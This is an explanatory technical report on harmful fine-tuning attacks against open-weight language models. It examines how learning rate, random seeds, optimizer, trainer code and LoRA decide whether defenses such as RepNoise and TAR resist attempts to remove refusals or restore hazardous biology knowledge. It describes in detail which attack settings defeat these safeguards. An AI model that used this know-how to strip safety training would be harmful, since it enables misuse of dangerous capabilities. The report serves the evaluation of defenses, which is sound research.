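# How learning rate, step count, optimizer and adapter choice change the outcome of harmful fine-tuning attacks

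## Harmful fine-tuning, its training settings, and two defenses

A harmful fine-tuning attack is further training that makes a safety-trained language model comply with harmful requests or regain hazardous knowledge. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning adjusts them again on a smaller set of examples. Developers routinely use it to make a model better at a particular job, and they also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Those refusals depend on the weights too, so more training can undo them.

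Anyone can run such an attack on an open-weight model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as one whose weights "are freely available for download". A company that offers a model only through its own service can filter requests, watch for misuse, patch the model or withdraw it, but it can't do these things to copies on other people's computers. For example, OpenAI could not reverse its release of gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The same paper reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and the concern is about the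 highly motivated users who have both.

Ordinary refusal training gives little protection against harmful fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains this by quoting earlier work by Jain and colleagues, which says that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Refusal training therefore leaves the ability to answer intact, and a little more training removes the refusals.

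In this literature, a defense is a change that the developer makes to a model before release so that a harmful fine-tuning attack will fail or require more resources. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Few Steps Further* that the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker then controls the data, the objective, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. An attacker who fails can also change a setting and start again from the same downloaded file. Developers therefore have to reason about what the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls "a distribution of possible downstream model variants".

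No defense can hold against unlimited effort, since an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. Papers on defenses therefore state a threat model, which describes what the attacker can do and how much of it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the ratings on safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. The threat model for a fine-tuning defense sets similar limits on the attacker's training settings.

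### What happens in a training run

Training a language model means lowering its loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss on one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 3, an open-weight model family from Meta, would have a loss of about 11.76. In a harmful fine-tuning attack, the target text is usually a compliant answer to a harmful request or a passage from a hazardous field, and lowering the loss makes the model more likely to produce such text.

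The gradient is a list with one number for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The training program computes the gradient on a few examples, called a batch, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such update is a step, and the number of examples in a batch is the batch size. The learning rate scales the size of the update. The weights barely change in the time available if the learning rate is too low, while a rate that is far too high damages the model's general abilities and may stop it from producing coherent sentences.

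An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. Steps and epochs are two ways of counting the same run, and the conversion is simple:

steps = examples × epochs / batch size

Zloczower and colleagues, for example, trained on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three epochs with a batch size of eight. That makes 9,000 × 3 / 8 = 3,375 steps. (When a computer cannot fit a whole batch in memory, it can add up gradients from several smaller groups before it updates the weights. The batch size in the formula is the total, which papers often call the "effective" batch size.)

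The learning rate usually changes during a run, and the rule for changing it is the schedule. Many schedules open with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs in a straight line from near zero to its peak. After that it may stay constant or decay. A common choice is cosine decay, which follows half a cosine wave down to zero:

η(t) = η_peak × ½ [1 + cos(π(t − w)/(T − w))]

Here η is the learning rate, t the current step, w the number of warm-up steps and T the total number of planned steps. The 3,375-step runs above had 337 warm-up steps, so at step 100 the learning rate had reached about 30 percent of its peak. When a paper gives a single learning rate for a run with a schedule, that rate is normally the peak.

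Finally, a run involves some randomness, such as the order of the training examples. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so using the same seed, code and hardware should in principle reproduce the run. A configuration is one full set of choices for all these settings. To find out what a defense contributes, evaluators run the same configuration on the defended model and on the undefended baseline, which is the same model without the defense, and compare the results.

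### Optimizers and adapters

The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. The plainest one is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. With θ for the weights and g for the gradient on the current batch, its update is

θ ← θ − ηg

Under this rule a weight with a large gradient moves a long way and a weight with a tiny gradient hardly moves at all. AdamW, which most of the attacks in this literature use in some form, behaves differently. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v):

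m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η [m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λθ]

The constants β₁ and β₂, typically 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly the averages change. Both averages start at zero and are too small early on, so at step t the rule uses the corrected values m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The last term, λθ, is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero. When λ is zero, the rule is plain Adam.

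The division by √v̂ matters most. On the first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the absolute value of g, so their ratio is close to 1 or −1 and each weight moves by about η, however small its gradient. With a gradient of 0.001 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, SGD moves a weight by 2 × 10⁻⁸. AdamW, ignoring weight decay, moves it by about 2 × 10⁻⁵, a thousand times as far. The same learning rate therefore produces very different attacks under the two optimizers. A defense that shrank the gradients on harmful text would slow SGD directly, but AdamW would cancel much of the shrinkage.

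So far every weight has been free to change, which is full fine-tuning. The main alternative is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the most common form of what papers call parameter-efficient fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, together called an adapter. Where the model had a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often around 16. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter adjusts 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. B usually starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged until the first update. The factor α/r scales the adapter's effect. For example, a rank of 16 and an α of 32 double it. Learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning are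 hard to compare because this factor acts alongside the learning rate and the adapter can change W only in a limited set of directions.

### RepNoise

Two defenses from 2024 became the standard test cases for questions about training settings. One is RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024). They presented it as the first defense against harmful fine-tuning of text-generating models that works when the defender has no control after the attacker obtains the weights.

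In Rosati and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has the model's weights and a set of harmful prompts with compliant answers. The attacker trains the model to lower its loss on those answers and succeeds once a harmfulness score passes a threshold set by the defender. A defense counts as viable if reaching the threshold takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. The defended model must also stay as capable as before, resist attacks that use examples absent from defense training, and remain trainable on harmless tasks. The last condition rules out defenses that make the model impossible to fine-tune at all.

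RepNoise started from the observation that safety training leaves harmful information in place inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations, or representations, and later layers compute the output from them. If the activations on harmful text looked like random noise, the reasoning went, an attacker would have little to build on. The method trains the model on a loss with three parts:

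loss = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

Here α and β are weights on parts of the loss, unrelated to LoRA's α or AdamW's β. The paper's pseudocode swaps them relative to the formula, which matters to anyone rebuilding RepNoise. The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's abilities. The noise term measures the distance, layer by layer, between the activations on harmful text and random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, subtracted so that training raises it. In practice, the method uses the logarithm of this loss to keep it from dominating the other two terms. Harmful and harmless examples came in pairs that shared a question, and the method masked the shared words so that it scrambled only the answers.

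The paper supports the design with a theorem that, roughly, training is least likely to produce a harmful model when it starts from weights whose activations carry the least information about harmful input. The proof relies on a simplified formula for the chance that training moves from one set of weights to another. To derive the formula, the authors drop the random part of training and set to zero another term that they acknowledge may matter a great deal. The theorem is therefore better read as motivation for the design than as a guarantee that it works. Their experiments on depth are more persuasive. When they froze the first ten layers during defense training, a light attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.73, compared with 0.08 when the defense could change every layer.

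That score came from a small classifier that Rosati and colleagues trained on BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers that human annotators labeled safe or unsafe. The classifier rates each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful, and the reported figure is the average over answers to 300 questions outside the attack data. It measures how readily a model produces harmful-looking answers, not whether those answers are correct. Other studies use related scores that are not directly comparable because they measure different things. On the test sets HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench, the harmfulness rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills, while the StrongREJECT judge rates how useful each response would be to the person asking.

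RepNoise looked strong in its 2024 tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, an older open-weight chat model from Meta. After attacks with 1,000 or 10,000 examples at three learning rates, the undefended baseline scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. The defense hardly changed general ability, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, going from 0.46 to 0.45. However, the defense in these main tests had trained on the same examples that the attack then used, which the paper describes as the best case for a defender. In a separate test, whole categories of harm, such as crime or privacy, were left out of the defense's training and then used in the attack. The scores still stayed at or below 0.14.

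According to the paper, higher learning rates and more data could still defeat RepNoise, which was also sensitive to its own settings. The defense also depended on knowing what kind of data the attacker would use. A model defended using BeaverTails data reached a harmfulness score of 0.74 after an attack with just 100 examples built from HEx-PHI, whose questions differ only slightly from those in BeaverTails in source and format.

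### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during defense training. The paper applied TAR to both refusals and hazardous knowledge, but the knowledge version was the main result and the focus of later work. In that version, the developer first removes the model's expertise in a field such as weapons-relevant biology, and the attacker tries to restore it by fine-tuning. The threat model allowed any fine-tuning within a reasonable compute limit but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards without changing its weights.

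The first stage, Random Mapping, resembles RepNoise. Each token in the hazardous text gets its own fixed random direction, and training turns the model's activations toward these directions at every layer while keeping the loss on ordinary text low. Random Mapping alone hides the hazardous knowledge but doesn't prevent fine-tuning from recovering it. A Llama-3-8B-Instruct model treated this way scored 27.3 percent on WMDP-Bio before any attack and an average of 59.4 percent after a set of fine-tuning attacks.

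WMDP-Bio is a test of four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25 percent. The questions cover expert knowledge close to directly dangerous facts but avoid the facts themselves, on the theory that a model without this knowledge will also lack the dangerous facts. The undefended model scored 70.5 percent. Unlike the harmfulness scores, WMDP-Bio measures what a model knows, not whether it would refuse a request.

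The second stage is where the rehearsal happens. Each of its 750 rounds goes as follows:

1. The program takes the current model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At points along this simulated attack, it measures how uncertain the attacked model is about hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on. The goal is for the model to stay as uncertain as possible, a state known as maximum entropy.
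3. It computes the gradient that would increase this uncertainty and applies it to the weights from before the attack, together with a second gradient that protects performance on ordinary text.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over simulated attacks, L_TR is low when the attacked model remains uncertain, L_retain covers ordinary text, and the two λs set the balance (4 and 1 in the main biology experiment). An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of each starting weight through all 64 steps of the attack. That is too expensive for a model with billions of weights, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the starting weights and ignores how the shift itself would change.

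Earlier methods tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did the same, the loss became enormous in the first few steps of the attack and then fell, which would delay a real attacker only briefly. When they instead trained the model for high entropy, meaning uncertainty in its predictions, the loss stayed high throughout the simulated attack and beyond its length. In one real attack of 1,000 steps, the loss never dropped below 7.

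TAR's results depended heavily on which attacks its developers simulated. An early version broke under attacks that trained on harmless text first and hazardous text second. When the developers added that pattern to the simulated attacks, the average WMDP-Bio score after attack fell from 50.2 to 31.3 percent. They took this as a sign that defenders can patch weaknesses as they find them. However, the simulated attacks covered a narrow range of settings. All six in the biology setting used AdamW, a batch size of 64, no warm-up and full fine-tuning, at one of two learning rates.

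The later tests were broader, with 28 attacks that varied the data, optimizer, schedule and batch size, some of them lasting 5,000 steps. The 31.3 percent is the average across all 28. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that strong tamper resistance for open-weight models might be possible, and that they were the first to show it. TAR lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the removed knowledge from 67.3 to 54.9 percent. They also reported that TAR failed against the two attacks that used LoRA, a gap they expected future work to close easily.

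### The attacks behind the 2024 claims

The two claims of durability rest on the following attacks.

| | RepNoise, 2024 | TAR (biology), 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Length of attack | 1,000 or 10,000 examples, one epoch | 1,000 steps in 26 attacks, 5,000 in two |
| Batch size | 8 | 64 in most, 32 or 128 in four |
| Peak learning rate | 3, 6 or 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁵ in most, 2 × 10⁻⁶ in two |
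| Optimizer | Adam | AdamW in most; three others |
| Warm-up | 10% of steps | None in most, 30 steps in three |
| Adapter | None listed | LoRA in two, full fine-tuning in 26 |
| Score after attack | 0.08–0.13 harmfulness | 31.3% on WMDP-Bio, on average |
| Undefended baseline | 0.47–0.74 harmfulness | 70.5% on WMDP-Bio |

The longest RepNoise attack used 10,000 examples at a batch size of eight, which makes 1,250 steps, more than the 1,000 steps of a typical TAR attack. But at a batch size of 64, the TAR attack goes through 64,000 examples, counting repeats, which is more than six times as many. In the last two rows, RepNoise's figures are a range over six attacks, while TAR's figure is an average, which could obscure a few successful attacks.

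Qi and colleagues later overturned some of the claims built on these two sets of results, and the TAR team narrowed its own claims. In the conference version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) claimed resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, tested 26 attacks in the biology setting, and cut the default attack length from 1,000 steps to 500.

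## Random seeds and training code: how much results vary when no setting changes

Two runs of the same attack can end differently even when every setting is identical. An evaluator needs to know how large these differences are before attributing a result to the learning rate or the optimizer. Against the RepNoise and TAR defenses, the differences are large enough to turn a failed attack into a successful one.

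Much of the variation comes from the order of the training examples. Each step computes its gradient at the weights the previous step produced, so a different order leads to different weights, and small early differences can grow. LoRA adds more variation because one of its two added matrices usually starts with random values. Results can also vary during evaluation, because a model that samples its tokens may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Greedy decoding avoids this by always taking the most probable next token.

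### RepNoise with the examples shuffled

Rosati and colleagues' attack code had no randomness. It fed the examples to the model in a fixed order and used greedy decoding, so rerunning an attack would have produced the same score. Qi and colleagues reran these attacks on the released RepNoise model with the original code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples. They ran five seeds for each combination of the three original learning rates and two dataset sizes, 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

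With data shuffling off, reruns reproduced the published harmfulness scores. With shuffling on, the published scores fell within the range of the five runs, but at learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵ the most harmful run scored almost as high as the undefended baseline. The published scores at these two rates were 0.10 to 0.13 for RepNoise and 0.72 to 0.74 for the baseline. Rosati and colleagues had reported their results accurately, but each result came from a single ordering of the data, and an attacker can try other orderings.

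Rosati and colleagues reported that RepNoise's resistance was statistically significant (p < 0.001). They presumably compared the scores of individual answers, since six attacks on each model are too few to produce a p-value that low. Such a test shows that the attacked RepNoise model gave less harmful answers than the attacked baseline in those particular runs, but it can't show what would happen in another run, because the data contain only one run per configuration.

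The training of the defense involves chance too. Rosati and colleagues used a seed of 42 throughout their main results and mentioned two others in an appendix. For attacks with 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, the differences were considerable:

- With seed 7, one epoch of training defeated RepNoise.
- With seed 42, RepNoise survived one epoch but not two.
- With seed 17, it held for up to three epochs.

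Rosati and colleagues' attack code had no randomness, so these seeds most likely changed how the defense itself turned out. They acknowledged the sensitivity to seeds as a limitation and gave it as their reason for not reporting averages over seeds.

It matters whether random variation comes from the defense or the attack, because the developer can repeat the defense training, while an attacker can repeat only the attack. A developer could train ten defended models with different seeds, test them all and release the most resistant one. The tests would have to include several attack seeds for each model, or the developer might pick one that had only faced a seed that happened to produce a weak attack.

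### TAR with five seeds

TAR's results varied in much the same way. Qi and colleagues chose three of the original full fine-tuning attacks, all of which ran for 1,000 steps using AdamW at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The first had a batch size of 32 and no warm-up, the second had a batch size of 64 and no warm-up, and the third had a batch size of 64 and 30 warm-up steps. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that the second attack raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45 percent and that the other two failed completely.

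Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times on the second version of the TAR biology model, which scored about 25 percent beforehand. The published scores again fell within the range of the five runs, but the best run in each of the three configurations exceeded 60 percent, not far below the 71 percent that the original model scored without TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed in 2024 that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps" of fine-tuning, but these attacks used 1,000 steps.

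Only the order of the training texts changed between runs. The attack data contained 6,046 texts, so 1,000 steps at a batch size of 64 went through the whole set between ten and eleven times, and every run covered the same texts about equally often. TAR is probably so sensitive to the order because it makes the first few updates unstable. A longer warm-up can prevent this instability.

Zhang (2025) found the same inconsistency in an MIT Master of Engineering thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which tested TAR against both full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. TAR made models more resistant than those without a safeguard, but the same attack succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others. Zhang called this a critical security risk because a single failure of the defense is enough for someone to misuse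 the model.

### Differences and faults in the code

The result of an attack also depends on the trainer, the program that runs the training, though papers usually describe an attack by listing its settings. Rosati and colleagues had written their own trainer to test the defense RepNoise, as had Tamirisa and colleagues for TAR. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with the standard Hugging Face trainer, which many people have used and improved over several years. The attacks on RepNoise then succeeded more consistently and left the model as harmful as the undefended baseline. The attacks on TAR became more stable and generally more successful.

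Part of the explanation may be a mistake in how the RepNoise attack code computed the loss. The texts in a batch have different lengths, so the program fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. If a batch contains one text of 60 tokens and one of 200, the program adds 140 padding tokens to the shorter text, and 35 percent of the batch's 400 positions are then padding. The loss should exclude these positions, which programmers using the Hugging Face library do by giving them the label −100. The RepNoise code instead used the input itself as the labels, so the loss covered the padding and the question as well as the harmful answer. Some of the training therefore went into predicting padding, which does not make a model more harmful.

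Qi and colleagues wrote their own trainer, which computed the loss on the answers alone. They also switched from greedy decoding to sampling when they tested the attacked RepNoise models. In their main text they describe the trainer as the only difference, but in their appendix they also list the change in decoding. The comparison shows that a competent reimplementation of the same attack works better, but not how much each change contributed. For someone assessing the defense, the improvement matters more than how much each change contributed, since real attackers are likely to use the standard tools.

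Qi and colleagues also found two problems with the RepNoise data. BeaverTails contains repeated questions with different answers and conflicting safety labels, and the original filtering accepted each label as given instead of using a majority vote. More seriously, 75.3 percent of the test items also appeared in the data for the defense training and the attack, although Rosati and colleagues had described the test samples as unseen. To check whether this overlap explained their results, Qi and colleagues built an attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions that did not overlap with each other or with the defense data. Using their own trainer, they again found no significant difference between the attacked RepNoise model and the attacked baseline.

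The settings in a paper can differ from those in its code. Rosati and colleagues give a batch size of eight, while Qi and colleagues list the official code's batch size as four. The longest attack takes 2,500 steps at a batch size of four, twice as many as at eight. Since Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores from the code, the code is probably the better record of the settings used.

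The fault in TAR's code was harder to notice because the code was set to shuffle the data. Qi and colleagues found that a later step, which prepares the data for training on several processors, could restore the original order or replace the user's seed with a default one. Someone could then change the seed, get the same order of examples and wrongly conclude that the result was stable. Qi and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the data before that step.

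Evaluation code can affect results as much as training code. The first version of the TAR biology model scored 24.0 percent on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, which looks like guessing. Without attacking the model, Qi and colleagues got a score of 39.8 percent by adding the special marker that normally opens a text for Llama 3, and above 45 percent by putting the questions in Llama 3's chat format and extracting the answers from the model's full responses. The developers traced the weakness to biology texts that had slipped into the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and they removed those texts before training the second version. When Qi and colleagues scored that version by its preferred answer letter, it stayed between 24 and 28 percent in all four combinations of marker and chat format.

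### How large the spread is in other studies

Fine-tuning gives somewhat unpredictable results even without a defense and on harmless data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open-weight models on two general question-and-answer datasets, using five seeds for each combination. They measured how many of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench each model fulfilled. The largest difference was in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which fulfilled 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

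Fraser and colleagues separated the variation caused by training from the variation caused by sampling answers. With greedy decoding, any difference between models had to come from training. Sampling, which they consider more realistic, added randomness in the answers. They also tested a single fine-tuned model five times, and its score varied more than the original model's. An evaluator who samples only one set of answers can therefore get an unusually high or low score for a model.

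Small test sets make this worse. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which introduces a defense based on small disturbances during training, reports two independent runs of the same configuration. After the attack, the model refused 20 percent of harmful requests in one run and 40 percent in the other, but the test was so small that this was a difference of only two responses. Several of the gaps between defenses in the same study were no larger.

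The differences between seeds are much larger with RepNoise than any that Fraser and colleagues found. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, compared RepNoise with their own defense, BECON, which tries to flatten the loss on harmful text around the released weights so that each attack step achieves little. They attacked Llama-2-7B with LoRA, using the 4,986 examples that Qi and colleagues had selected, and measured the percentage of answers to 699 harmful questions that a moderation model flagged. To save computing power, they first ran everything with one seed. They then used three seeds to repeat two configurations, one with 20 epochs of training and one with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

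| Defense and attack | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, 20 epochs | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 |
| BECON, 20 epochs | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 |
| RepNoise, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| BECON, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 0.8 |

Lower scores are better for the defender. RepNoise beat BECON in both configurations with the first seed but lost in both with the other two. The first seed alone would have given the wrong ranking at 20 epochs and a large gap at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, where the averages are nearly equal.

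Two things limit this comparison. Nguyen and colleagues say they reran both methods, but not whether the new seeds changed the defense training, the attack or both. They also chose to repeat configurations where RepNoise had done better than their own defense. Results chosen this way should get worse on average when rerun, because some of them were lucky. RepNoise had also scored lower than BECON after 50 epochs and at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but those configurations still have only one seed. However, the selection can't explain why RepNoise's scores varied so much more than BECON's.

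These standard deviations give a rough idea of how big an effect must be before it means anything. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s. For RepNoise at 5 × 10⁻⁵, that is about 28 points, so two runs of the same configuration could easily differ by 50. For BECON it is about one point. With five runs per configuration, the standard deviation of the difference between two averages would be

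20.1 × √(2/5) ≈ 12.7 points

for RepNoise, which is still large. These figures are only approximate, as three runs are few for estimating a standard deviation, and RepNoise's scores look more like two clusters than a bell curve.

Nguyen and colleagues' results also show how a lucky seed can be mistaken for the effect of a setting. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, RepNoise scored 9.6 with the first seed but 46.2 and 42.2 with the other two. With the first seed alone, the rise to 54.5 at 1 × 10⁻⁴ would suggest a sharp threshold between learning rates where the defense works and those where it fails, but most of that rise came from the choice of seed.

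### What a few runs can establish

Suppose an attack on a particular model succeeds with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that succeeds 20 percent of the time will probably look like a failure to an evaluator who runs it once. An attacker who runs it five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once. On average, the attacker needs 1/p runs to succeed, where p is the success rate. That is five runs here, compared with one for an attack that always works. The defense has therefore made the attack harder, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the model resists it.

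The same formula shows how little an evaluator learns from a short series of failures. If five runs all fail, the true success rate could still be fairly high. To find the upper limit at 95 percent confidence, the evaluator looks for the value of p at which five failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Five failures in five runs are compatible with an attack that succeeds almost half the time. The table gives the results for other numbers of runs.

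| Runs | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 20% | Highest true rate compatible with no successes (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 49% | 63% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 14% |

A successful run is much more informative than a failed one because it proves that the attack can work. Several successes can also put a rough lower limit on how often it works. Qi and colleagues found at least one run that scored above 60 percent on WMDP-Bio in each of their three TAR configurations. If only 10 percent of runs in every configuration could score that high, a set of five runs would have a 41 percent chance of including at least one, and the chance of this happening in all three configurations would be only about 7 percent. Strong attacks on TAR were therefore probably not rare.

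Ruling out an unreliable attack takes far more work than finding one. To show with 95 percent confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5 percent of the time, an evaluator would need 59 runs with no successes. Doing this for all 28 attacks in TAR's original biology evaluation would take 1,652 runs and would cover only those 28 configurations.

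## Learning rate: why a defense can hold in one range and fail in another

A defense can work at one learning rate and fail at another, so testing it at only one rate can miss the failure. In the RepNoise paper, Rosati and colleagues also tested a simpler defense that raised the loss on harmful text but left out the noise term. They attacked it by fine-tuning on 351 toxic passages for four epochs, then scored the toxicity of the model's writing from 0 to 1. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the defended model scored 0.00 and the undefended baseline 0.40, but at 6 × 10⁻⁵ they scored 0.77 and 0.74.

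Chance may explain part of this jump, since each score comes from one run. However, the same defense also weakened in the question-answering test with 1,000 examples. At learning rates of 3, 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the defended model's harmfulness scores were 0.26, 0.64 and 0.77, while the baseline's were 0.47, 0.73 and 0.74.

### A worked example

Gradient descent on a simple quadratic loss shows how this can happen. Let e be the distance between a weight and its best value, and let the loss be ½ce². The number c is the curvature, which is large if the loss rises steeply on either side of the minimum and small if it rises gently. The gradient is ce, so one step at learning rate η turns the error e into

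e − ηce = (1 − ηc)e

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, this factor is 0.9, and the error shrinks tenfold in 22 steps. If the curvature is 0.01, the factor is 0.999 and the same reduction takes 2,302 steps.

Suppose a defense lowers the curvature of the loss on harmful text from 1 to 0.01, and an evaluator tests it with a 1,000-step attack. At a learning rate of 0.1, 37 percent of the initial error remains, so the defense seems to work. Raising the rate to 1 cuts the error to a tenth within 230 steps and nearly eliminates it by step 1,000.

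The attacker can't keep raising the learning rate, because other directions in the same model may still be steep. In a direction with a curvature of 1, each step multiplies the offset from the minimum by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. When η is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it than before. When η is above 2, each step ends up farther away, and training diverges.

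| Learning rate | Steps for a tenfold reduction, c = 1 | Steps for a tenfold reduction, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 2,302 |
| 1 | 1 | 230 |
| 1.9 | 22 | 121 |
| 2.1 | Never: the error grows 10% per step | 109 |

The steep direction therefore limits how much a higher rate can help in the shallow one. With these two curvatures, the shallow direction takes at least 114 steps at any stable rate.

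In real fine-tuning, a language model's loss isn't quadratic, so its curvature changes as the weights move, and each batch gives a slightly different gradient. AdamW also rescales the gradient for every weight, so a shallow direction may not slow it down much. But the learning rate still limits how far the weights can travel. Each step moves a weight by roughly η, so 500 steps can move it by about 0.0005 at η = 10⁻⁶ and 0.015 at η = 3 × 10⁻⁵. The example also has a single goal, whereas an attacker wants a model that gives harmful answers and still works.

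### When the rate is too low

Almost any defense looks effective when the attack uses a low learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defenses against attacks that tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge. Most of the models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacks used AdamW and three seeds at each learning rate, and the paper reports how many steps the model needed to score above 60 percent on WMDP-Bio. The table below shows some of the averages, including those for ELM, a method for erasing a model's knowledge of a subject.

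| Model | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | Not reached (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

"Not reached" means that the score was still below 60 percent after 510 steps, apparently the longest run. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, seven of the nine defenses tested had this result. At 8 × 10⁻⁶, all nine failed after an average of 30 to 90 steps.

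TAR's results show how a delay can look like lasting resistance. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the attack took about four times as many steps on TAR as on the undefended model. At 10⁻⁶, the attack took 93 steps even on the undefended model, so a defense that only slowed it sixfold would have held until the run ended. TAR may have done better than that, as its score had risen by less than two points by then.

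The 60 percent target also makes some of the defenses look stronger than they are. The undefended model scored only 48.2 percent before the attack, so an attacker could restore all the lost knowledge without reaching 60 percent. At the lowest learning rate, the attack raised the score of a model defended with RMU, another unlearning method, to 55.8 percent. This counts as resisting the attack, even though the score is higher than the undefended model's original 48.2 percent.

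Whether a learning rate is low depends on the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model from scratch on data with hazardous biology texts removed. Even the version trained on unfiltered data learned effectively only at 10⁻⁵ or above. The filtered model stayed below 60 percent for 510 steps at 10⁻⁵ but passed it after 126 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

An evaluator can spot some of these weak tests by checking whether the model learned anything else. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B for 20 epochs on 5,000 examples. A fifth were harmful, and the rest were school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The mixture imitates a customer who slips harmful examples into the data for a company's fine-tuning service. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model flagged, followed by the percentage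 of mathematics problems solved.

| Defense | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 52.8 / 4.3 | 70.3 / 14.0 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 79.8 / 23.3 |
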